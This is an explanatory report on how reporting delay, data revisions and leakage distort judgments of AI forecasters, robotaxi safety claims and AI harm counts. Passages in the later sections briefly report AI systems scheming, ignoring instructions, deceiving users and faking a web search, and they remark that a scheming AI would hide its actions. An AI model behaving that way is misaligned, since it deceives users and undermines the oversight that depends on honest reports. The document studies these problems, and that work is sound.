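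Forecasters have good reason to object if the platform changes the scoring formula or the assumed error rate after seeing who would benefit. The platform should therefore publish the formula, the scoring dates and the method for estimating the error rate before the question opens. After that, only new evidence about the harms can change a score, and predicting what that evidence will show is part of the forecaster's job.

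## Testing AI forecasters on revised or missing outcomes

Waiting years for final scores is especially awkward when the forecaster is an AI model, because its developer may have replaced it by the time the last reports arrive. Developers therefore often test models on past periods, which is called backtesting. A backtest can cover a year of forecasts in an afternoon, but it is fair only if the model gets only the data that was available on each forecast date.

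A backtest on revised data gives a forecaster information it would not have had at the time. Suppose a state reports 60 hospital admissions for one week, and late reports later raise the figure to 100. A forecaster predicts that the next week will match the last one, give or take 15. Its forecast at the time is 45 to 75, but in a backtest on the revised data it is 85 to 115. If the next week has 106 admissions, the backtest forecast is correct, while the upper limit of the original forecast was 31 admissions too low.

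### The weighted interval score

Epidemiologists usually judge such forecasts by the weighted interval score (WIS), which rewards ranges that are both narrow and right. Take a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

(u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so every admission outside the range costs 20 points. The WIS combines several ranges with the forecaster's median. For K ranges, it is

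[½ × (error of the median) + sum of (α ÷ 2) × (interval score)] ÷ (K + ½).

Lower scores are better, and the score for a single-number forecast is its absolute error. The table shows the scores for the example, treating each range as a 90% range.

| Data used | Median and range | Interval score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 60 (45–75) | 30 + 20 × 31 = 650 | (23 + 32.5) ÷ 1.5 = 37 |
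| As later revised | 100 (85–115) | 30 | (3 + 1.5) ÷ 1.5 = 3 |

The revised data cut the score by more than 90% without any improvement in the method.

### Google's 11% lead over the CDC

A prominent backtest of this kind used the CDC's COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from dozens of teams and combines them into an ensemble. Each forecast covers 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each place and week, it gives 23 quantiles, which are a median and the endpoints of 11 ranges.

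*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system. A language model rewrites a forecasting program, the system runs and scores the new version, and a search procedure chooses which version to rewrite next. In the COVID-19 test, each search went through 2,000 versions. For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, ERA chose a model by its performance over the previous six weeks. ERA's average weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, was 26, against 29 for the CDC ensemble.

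The CDC's teams had submitted their forecasts in real time, while ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, which included corrections to figures from months earlier. Aygün and colleagues disclose this in their methods section and say that their approach does not account for possible differences from the data available on each forecast date. ERA also chose its models by testing them on corrected figures, so a model could do well without allowing for later corrections to the most recent figure.

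No referee raised the problem in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published. One came close by asking for graphs of the forecasts where ERA's advantage was greatest. The referee was concerned that ERA might have been lucky, because a low, flat forecast with a narrow range scores well in some periods. The published supplement includes such graphs, and critics later found a clue in them. The CDC's forecasts for Washington DC and Puerto Rico repeatedly failed to line up with the data just before them, as would be expected if those data had changed after the forecasts were made.

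### Where the lead came from

The critics were Johannes Bracher and Sebastian Funk, who published *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* in August 2026. They put the scores more precisely at 25.9 and 29.1, an improvement of 11%. Using data from the Google team, they sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised. The table gives ERA's average score divided by the CDC ensemble's, so a value below 1 means ERA did better.

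| Later change in the last available figure | Share of cases | ERA's score ÷ CDC's score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble tied where the data had barely changed, but ERA led by 31% where the last figure had been revised by more than 25%. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference. In those nine, the ensemble's average score was 189 and ERA's was 88. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of the difference, and data from holiday weeks are especially prone to revision.

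Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains almost all of ERA's lead. The table doesn't quite prove this on its own, because ERA still led by 5–8% where the last figure had changed by between 1% and 10%. Sorting cases by the change in the number of admissions gives their conclusion stronger support, because ERA led by only 2% in the 61% of cases where the last figure changed by no more than 10 admissions.

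A better model might also gain most in turbulent weeks, and those could be the same weeks whose figures officials later revise. Running ERA again on archived copies of the data would separate the two explanations, but Bracher and Funk re-analysed its existing forecasts instead. Still, their graphs of the nine largest revisions show the ensemble following early figures that turned out to be wrong, which is hard to explain by ERA being a better model.

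Their analysis doesn't cover another of the Google paper's claims, that 14 ERA models beat the ensemble. That comparison used forecasts from only three weeks in April 2025, and the models had the same advantage of revised data.

In its supplement, the Google team had argued that ERA's improvement came from better predictions "rather than statistical artifacts". Bracher and Funk promised to link to any reply to their criticism, and the August version of their paper contains no such link.

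### The real-time trial

Repeating the contest without revised data would be a stronger response, and Google had already begun doing this. In November 2025 it started submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC, and it later added forecasts for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google's flu model among the contributors.

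*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC's ensembles in the 2025–26 season. According to *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, a May 2026 Google Research post, the system had the best average score of the season for all three diseases.

These results are much stronger evidence than the backtest, because Google submitted the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. One weakness is that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, was a consultant on the project and co-wrote the new paper. Another is that RSV had no public leaderboard in April, and Google Research (2026) relied on internal analysis for that disease. Other researchers can still check the scores, because the forecasts went to shared platforms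 in advance.

The trial does not re-establish the 11% lead. The earlier system selected a single model for each period, whereas the new one combined several. The leaderboard scores Google published in April were also calculated from logarithms of admissions, so they measure proportional errors. On the ordinary scale, an error of 100 admissions counts equally in California and Wyoming, so populous states dominate the average. Bracher and Funk find the real-time result convincing and see no conflict with their own, partly because relative performance can vary a lot from season to season.

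Real-time trials suit hospital admissions because the counts mostly stop changing within weeks. But a trial covering one year of events would take three years for a list of harms that takes 24 months to fill in.

### What a fair backtest requires

Archived vintages make a fairer backtest possible, but later information can leak in through the training targets as well as the inputs. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) sets out rules for economic data that also apply to these targets. Suppose a model learns to predict each figure's value 180 days after its first release. A backtest dated 1 January 2027 must then exclude from training the 180-day value of any figure first released after early July 2026, because that value did not exist yet.

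Ahmed also warns that restricting a model's inputs can't remove what it learned in training. A language model trained in 2029 may have had reports of chatbot deaths from 2027 in its training data, even if the tester gives it only documents from 2027. Testers can avoid this by using events from after the model's training data end. When reports arrive late, they need to check the report date as well as the event date. Training data up to mid-2028 would cover some of the deaths from 2027, but not those that came to light later.

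To measure the effect of leakage, Ahmed proposes running two versions of the same model, one with access to later revisions and one without. So far the tests have used only synthetic data. They confirm that the software works and illustrate that leakage can change measured performance, but they don't show how large the effect is in real statistics or whether Ahmed's method forecasts better.

### The choice of release can change the winner

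Even a backtest with no leakage has to specify which vintage, or published version, of the outcome data it scores forecasts against. The US job figures for September 2026 show how much the choice of vintage can matter. Suppose one model had forecast 30,000 new jobs and another 5,000.

| Release | Official figure | Error of the 30,000 forecast | Error of the 5,000 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29,000 | 1,000 | 24,000 |
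| Second | 60,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 |
| Third | 3,000 | 27,000 | 2,000 |

The first model wins on the first two releases and loses on the third. A reversal in one month's data could be chance, but rankings can also change systematically. Ahmed notes that forecasts of the first release and of a later one serve different users, and that the same model need not be best at both. If an agency usually revises high inflation readings downwards, the best forecast of a high first release will usually be too high for the later one.

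Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, turns a forecast of the first release into a forecast of a later one by using the identity

later figure = forecast + error in predicting the first release + revision.

The method estimates the typical revision separately for different first readings and months of the year. These estimates don't require forecasts, so the method can use periods for which nobody saved one. For one measure of US inflation, the typical test had 258 past revisions available but only 49 periods with a forecast, a first release and a later release.

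On real data for four US inflation measures, Kuang's method had interval scores 27–28% lower than a more complex model that also allows for revisions. A version of Kuang's method that gave recent data more weight produced ranges about a third narrower than the complex model's, and they contained the same number of outcomes, 124 of 134. These results are for later releases, so they don't show that the method would do better on first releases.

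### Letting AI decide the answers

Testing forecasters also requires many questions with reliable answers, and producing these by hand is slow. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them the following January. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. For the 131 questions on which their answers differed, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gave a further judgment.

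An expert then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four errors. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions should have been annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% range from 1.6% to 9.8%. Each question took 13 minutes on average, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

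Agreement between the agents is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed copy on 100 or more. A mistake that all three made never reached Opus 4.5.

The agents had particular trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. Gemini failed on a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five names linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list. It treated the lack of news as evidence that this had not happened, when it should have searched the official database. Most No answers about AI harm depend on a similar lack of reports, which may only mean that the reports are late.

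Some agents also ignored the vintage of their sources. One question asked whether a US government page would list any new road safety grants between mid-October and the end of December. Gemini looked at the page as it stood in January, saw an update date within the period and answered. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognised that the current page could not answer the question or found archived copies from the right dates.

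### What a 5% error rate does to a leaderboard

Among the forecasting models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149, GPT-5 Mini had 0.155, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.165 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Resolution errors could change such a ranking mainly if they go in one direction.

Suppose a harm happened but the resolver records No. A forecast p should have scored (1 − p)² but scores p² instead, a change of

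p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1.

If one forecaster gave 40% and another 30%, the error moves the gap between their scores by 2 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.20 in favour of the lower forecast. An error rate of 5% means about 75 wrong answers out of 1,499. The table assumes that the two forecasts differ by 10 percentage points on each of those wrong answers.

| Direction of the 75 errors | Effect on the gap between the average scores |
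|---|---|
| Random | Typically about 0.001 either way |
| All are harms recorded as No | 75 × 0.20 ÷ 1,499 = 0.010 in favour of the lower forecaster |

Random errors would rarely change the order of the five models. One-sided errors could reverse the 0.006 gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and would nearly close the 0.015 gap between the top two. Adding questions reduces the effect of random errors but not of one-sided errors. A platform that knows how many harms its resolver misses can adjust the scores for those misses.

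The study's results give little information about whether its resolver erred more often towards Yes or No. The models gave Yes an average probability of 37–42%, while 29% of questions resolved Yes. Bosse and colleagues interpret this gap as a bias in the models towards Yes, but a resolver that missed real events would produce the same pattern. The expert found one error in each direction, but two cases are far too few to rule out this explanation. The expert's check also can't reveal events that nobody had yet reported.

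Random errors in the recorded outcomes will matter more as forecasters improve. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who is always certain and always right gets a Brier score of 0.05 instead of 0, while one who says 50% every time still gets 0.25. The best forecasters' scores therefore fall within a narrower range, and each error hurts the more certain forecasters most.

### Checking forecasts against each other

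Some tests don't need outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that at least 50 people will die in ways linked to chatbots, and a 40% chance that fewer than 50 will, at least one forecast is wrong. A trader could sell the forecaster a $1 contract on each outcome at those prices, collect $1.10, and pay out $1 whatever happened. The guaranteed profit of 10 cents measures the inconsistency.

Other checks compare forecasts on related questions. The probability of at least 100 deaths can't exceed the probability of at least 50. The probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

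*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, 2023) looks for contradictions in the answers of AI systems when people struggle to judge whether those answers are correct. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would be worse in later years than in earlier ones, which is impossible because a record can only improve. The paper also reports contradictions in a chess engine that plays better than any human. Failing a check therefore proves that a system has made a mistake, but not that it is worse than the alternatives.

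*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which Paleka, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues first released in 2024, measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it, then compared this measure with Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. More consistent language-model forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The team also released a set of questions that resolve in 2028, which will test whether the relationship holds over longer periods.

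A forecaster can be consistent but inaccurate, even if consistency and accuracy are correlated across existing models. Suppose a forecaster calculates every probability from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with an average of 30 chatbot deaths. Its forecasts pass every consistency check, and they give less than a 0.1% chance of at least 50 deaths. If the true average is 60, the chance is more than 90%. A model that learned from early, incomplete counts could easily make this mistake, because its forecasts would all be too low.

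Developers could also weaken the correlation by training for consistency. A program can remove contradictions from a set of forecasts without any new information about the world. Consistency checks are most useful for finding faults before outcomes arrive, and less useful for ranking systems whose developers know about the checks.

### Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is another way to score forecasts before the outcome is known. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed it in a 2021 paper, *Reciprocal Scoring*. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, who work separately on the same question, and gets a better score the closer the prediction is. If forecasters expect the other group to investigate carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

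The researchers tested the method on questions that eventually had answers, and forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes. The researchers also used it for questions that could never have answers, asking two teams of top forecasters how different pandemic policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths. Agreement between the teams can show that the reasoning is repeatable, but no outcome can confirm the estimates, because only one set of policies was tried.

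This makes the method attractive for harms that never enter any record, such as chatbot-linked deaths that no family reports. A serious weakness is that it rewards private knowledge only if the forecaster expects the other group to have it too. Suppose everyone in the other group has read the same news coverage and puts a risk at 20%, while one forecaster has good evidence that it is 40%. Under squared error, that forecaster receives a penalty of (0.40 − 0.20)² = 0.04 for reporting 40% and no penalty for reporting 20%.

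The problem could be worse for AI forecasters, because two copies of the same model would predict each other's answers almost perfectly while missing all the same things, and even different models are trained on much of the same text. Using separate groups of people and models trained by different companies would help, though all of them would still be working from reported harms. Evaluators could also mix in questions that will resolve soon, without telling forecasters which ones. Accuracy on those questions would show whether the groups know something or merely agree, at least for harms that come to light quickly.

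## How delay distorts judgments of AI safety

Most people who look at harm counts are not scoring forecasters. They want to know whether a product is safe, or whether a new version is safer than the last one. The number of reports in hand on a given day is, on average, the sum over all past months of

harm rate × exposure × share ever reported × completeness.

Only the harm rate, the number of harms per use, measures how safe the product is. The other three factors can also change the count. Completeness is lowest for the latest months, which people use to judge the newest systems.

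### A new model that looks safer

Suppose an older AI model and its replacement each cause 20 harms in their first quarter on the market. People use them equally, and every harm is eventually reported. All the reports about the older model's first quarter have arrived, so its count is 20. The newer model's first quarter has just ended, and only 40% of its harms have been reported, so its count is 8. The developer could truthfully announce that recorded harms had fallen by 60%, even though the two models are equally dangerous.

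Dividing the 8 reports by 0.40 gives the correct estimate of 20. Comparing the models at the same age would also show no improvement, because the older one would have had about 8 reports at that age too.

Delay can also hide a real improvement. If the newer model caused half as many harms, it would have about 4 reports at this stage. This would be weak evidence of improvement, because a model with no improvement would have 4 or fewer about 10% of the time by chance. Once the counts were complete, the newer model would have 10 reports against an expected 20, which chance alone would produce only about 1% of the time.

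One simple precaution is to leave out the latest months. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) published a safety analysis on 24 June that stopped at the end of March. Waymo also identifies the version of the data in its release notes. For an earlier update, Waymo (2025) lists the publication date, the last month covered and the date of the federal crash file, but the notes give two different dates for that file, 15 April and 15 May.

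### What a record of zero allows

A product with no recorded harms may still be dangerous. If each of n uses has a small chance p of causing harm, the chance of no harms is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. The usual 95% upper bound on the harm rate after n uses with no harms is therefore 3 ÷ n. For one million conversations with no harms, the bound is 3 harms per million conversations.

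This bound assumes that any harm would already be on record. If a share r of harms ever gets reported, and a share c of those reports has arrived, the expected number of reports is n × p × c × r. The upper bound becomes

3 ÷ (n × c × r).

The table gives the bound for one million conversations and no reports.

| Completeness (c) | Share ever reported (r) | Upper bound, harms per million |
|---|---|---|
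| 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 40% | 100% | 7.5 |
| 100% | 30% | 10 |
| 40% | 30% | 25 |
| 40% | 1% | 750 |

The last row shows why we can infer little from a clean record about harms that people rarely report. Abraham and colleagues call the lowest of their six phases "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against treating it as evidence that a harm is absent.

The completeness figure, c, has to be an average over uses. If half the conversations took place two years ago and half last month, c is (100% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 70%. It can be much lower for a fast-growing product, because most of the product's use is recent. If use has grown by 10% a week for a long time, half of all use took place in about the last seven weeks.

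### Testing Tesla's claim of zero

Tesla's vice president of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors on 22 July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". He said any reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

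Even if every notable incident was already known, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 0.38 = 7.9 notable incidents per million miles. Waymo publishes crash rates for human drivers in the areas where it operates, which allow a rough comparison.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of zero at the human rate | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
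| Any reported injury | 3.91 | 1.5 | 23% | 0.77 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 0.09 | 92% | 13 million |

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have a good chance of the same clean record. The human rates may also be too high for this comparison, which would make a clean record even less surprising. The Standard notes that Tesla's service is often limited to outlying areas, where crashes are probably less frequent.

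It is also unclear what counts as "notable". Two days before the call, Electrek (2026) described four newly released crash reports, at least two of them about crashes in May. In one, a Tesla in Dallas turned into a car park entrance at 5 mph and hit a metal chain. If that car had no safety monitor on board, the crash contradicts Elluswamy's description, though not necessarily the claim that nothing notable happened.

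Tesla presumably learns of most crashes quickly, so this delay mainly affects outsiders who want to check its claims. But even a company's own records of a crash's severity can change later. Electrek's earlier list of Tesla's first three reported robotaxi crashes, all from July 2025, included only one with an injury. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla had since updated a report on a July 2025 crash from property damage to an injury requiring hospital treatment.

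Waymo's claim that its cars have 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers is much stronger. It is based on 220.6 million miles, about 580 times Tesla's figure. The published rates imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Some cases may be missing, because Waymo relies on initial crash reports and lists serious-injury status as "unknown" if the police report has not arrived. But even if ten more crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo would have 13 against 50, or 74% fewer. Reporting delay is therefore unlikely to overturn the result, though the analysis is Waymo's own and depends on its choice of human benchmark.

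### When counts exaggerate the danger

Growing use, media attention and early mistakes about what caused a harm can all make a product look more dangerous than it is. Whether they outweigh the effect of delay depends mostly on how old the count is. The table shows how large each effect would have to be, on its own, for the newer model's count to exceed the older model's if both were equally harmful per use.

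| Distortion | Newer count 40% complete | Newer count 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| Growing use | Use more than 2.5 times as high | Use more than 1.11 times as high |
| Media attention | Share ever reported more than 2.5 times as high | Share ever reported more than 1.11 times as high |
| Attributions later withdrawn | More than 60% of reports | More than 10% of reports |

Delay usually distorts very recent counts more than growth in use does. After a year or so, few reports are still missing, and even modest growth in use has the larger effect.

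Use can also grow fast enough to outweigh the undercount that late reports cause in recent data. Elluswamy said that Tesla's unsupervised mileage had grown at a double-digit weekly rate for months. Growth of 10% a week multiplies mileage by about 3.5 in a quarter, so reported crashes would rise even if only 40% of the latest quarter's crashes had been reported so far and the cars had become no more dangerous.

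A crash count is hard to interpret without mileage. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, wrote in November that Tesla's Cybercabs had been in eight crashes in the two months since their service launched. That would be 80 crashes per million miles if the cars had driven 100,000 miles, but only 4 per million if they had driven 2 million. Many of the crashes could also be minor, since robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the collision changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

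Media attention matters most when a harm suddenly becomes a news topic. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. If stories like this double the share of harms that are ever reported, even a complete count of reports will double while the number of harms stays the same.

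Withdrawn attributions matter most when a count is small and its cases are disputed. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. A list that accepts allegations would have counted this death at first. Fortune (2026) reported in July that federal investigators had found that the driver overrode the software by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

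### Testing a fivefold rise in AI scheming

Critics of AI companies also rely on recent counts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research group, collected posts on the social network X in which users showed AI systems misbehaving. It was looking for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that monthly incidents rose from 65 in October–November 2025 to 319 in February–March 2026, a 4.9-fold increase.

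The number of reported incidents depends not only on how AI agents behave but also on how much people use them and how often they post about problems. The study therefore doesn't establish Common Dreams' claim that AI systems were disobeying commands "nearly five times as often as they did in October". If people gave agents three times as many tasks and were 1.6 times as likely to post about a problem, reports would rise 4.8-fold with no change in the agents' behaviour.

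Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in public attention. Posts that passed their first, looser filter for scheming rose 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If the 1.7-fold rise captured all the growth in use and posting, the underlying rate of incidents would still have risen 2.9-fold. But neither comparison measures how many tasks people gave to agents. Users may also have started posting better evidence, which would turn vague complaints into countable incidents.

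How the researchers selected incidents adds some uncertainty. A language model scored each post out of 9, and the researchers counted those that scored at least 5, after merging duplicates. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a small change in the model's scoring could change the total substantially. The model's scores agreed well with those of human experts on a test set of 52 posts, but screenshots are easy to fake. Delay matters little here, since people usually post such screenshots soon after the event.

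Williams and Scurrell interpret the rising incident totals in the AI Index as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. Growth in use alone could produce the same rise. Still, if use grows fivefold while the harm rate stays constant, five times as many people get hurt, and regulators may reasonably respond to that even if no individual product has become less safe.

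### Benchmarks as forecasts of harm

Developers can compare models before release, without waiting for incident reports, by running safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Someone who uses a better score to argue that a model will hurt fewer people is forecasting harm, and only later harm data can show whether the forecast was right.

There are reasons to doubt forecasts of harm based on safety benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared four safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that models ranked differently depending on the benchmark. Two different rankings can't both be correct about the same harm, though they might be correct about different harms. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by agents, labelling every case "unsafe" scored higher than five of the systems did. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*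 (2026) cites earlier evidence that many safety scores correlate strongly with general capability. A higher score may therefore partly reflect greater capability, and people may give more capable models riskier work.

Benchmarks also leave out how often each danger arises in practice. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how common such requests are. For example, if 0.1% of one million conversations are about self-harm, and the model responds unsafely in 1% of those, it will give about 10 unsafe responses. The benchmark can't show how many of the 10 will lead to an injury, so that number has to come from late and incomplete records.

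Rare harms are hard to measure even with a perfectly realistic benchmark. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that for a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model below 5%. Rarer harms are more difficult. Kaur also calculates that on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, a model that fails once in 1,000 responses would have no failures 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 would have none 77% of the time, so a result with no failures barely distinguishes the two models.

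### Have test results predicted what happened later?

The closest thing to a validation study is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted how often it misbehaved, such as by producing banned content or deceiving the user. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

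When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. On the types of banned content that OpenAI's standard tests also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while those tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

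This study could check its forecasts soon after release because it measured what the model wrote, not whether anyone came to harm, which can take years to establish. The forecast and the check also used the same graders, so both would miss any problem the graders couldn't recognise. A simulation would also probably miss very rare failures, since 1 million conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

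No published study appears to have compared models' safety scores before release with the number of people they later harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a partial test in medicine, where models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions. A full test would need each model's safety score, how much it was used, and a count of harms over the same length of time after release. It would also need many models, because with only four, the rankings by score and by harm would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

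In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents that harmed children or plausibly could have, and assigned each one a main type of failure. Of these incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor.

| Main type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, design or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
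| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to create fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so a test of the app's effects on its users would not have protected them. Such cases show which routes to harm a benchmark does not cover and can suggest what to test next.

The incident counts in Jiao and colleagues' study can't show that models with good scores were dangerous, because the study doesn't compare scores, despite its title. The percentages also depend on judgement. The researchers classified Sewell Setzer's death under deployment, as a case of misleadingly human-like design, but someone else might have blamed the model's replies. Agreement between the people who classified the incidents was only moderate, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about types of failure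 provisional. The counts also can't show whether children are becoming safer, partly because an incident's date may be the year it happened or the year someone reported it.

### Acting early or waiting

A regulator who sees 8 reports about the newer model but suspects the true number is 20 has to choose between restricting it now and waiting for better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of choice an "evidence dilemma".

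Waiting has diminishing returns. Suppose the model continues to cause 20 harms a quarter, and reports arrive at the pace in the earlier nowcasting example. Waiting until the count is six months old instead of one month old raises its completeness from 40% to 75%, but about 33 more harms occur in the meantime. Waiting another six months raises completeness only to 90%, while 40 more harms occur.

Acting early can also do harm. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have 3.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If the figures are right, a pause that returned 10 million miles to human drivers would cause about 32 additional injury crashes. A regulator who had restricted Tesla's software because of the driver's account in Katy would have acted on a mistake.

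As a rough rule, a restriction is worthwhile if

probability that the product is dangerous × harm prevented if it is > cost of the restriction.

If a six-month restriction would prevent 40 harms from a dangerous model, and the lost benefits are as bad as 10 harms, the regulator should act when the probability of danger exceeds 25%. Demanding near certainty would make sense only if the lost benefits were almost as bad as the harms prevented. A temporary restriction with a fixed review date does less damage if the regulator is wrong, and the regulator can schedule the review for when most of the missing reports should have arrived.

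### Would a catastrophe be obvious?

The objection that delay matters only for small harms is largely right about sudden disasters with many deaths in one place, because nobody would need a database to notice them. In the conflict data from Africa, events with more deaths tended to enter the record sooner.

People can notice a disaster immediately without knowing what caused it. The world learned of the strike on the school in Minab almost immediately, yet nine months later the Pentagon had not released its findings, and the role of AI remained in dispute. If an AI system helped cause a blackout or a financial crash, investigators might need months to discover its role, while other companies continued to run the same system.

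Large harms can also be hard to notice when they are spread across many people. Official counts of COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021 missed more than half of the excess deaths later estimated, even though the pandemic was closely watched around the world. A chatbot that slightly raised the risk of suicide among hundreds of millions of users could cause many deaths without any single case standing out. A scheming AI system would also try to hide what it was doing.

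The lack of an AI catastrophe so far would be weak evidence of safety even if every catastrophe were immediately obvious. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If the annual risk of a catastrophe had been constant, four years without one would rule out only an annual risk above 53%, at the 95% confidence level. The risk has probably changed, too, since today's systems are far more capable than those of 2022. Regulators who wait for an obvious catastrophe will learn about the danger too late to prevent that catastrophe. Smaller harms may give earlier warning, but they take the longest to count.
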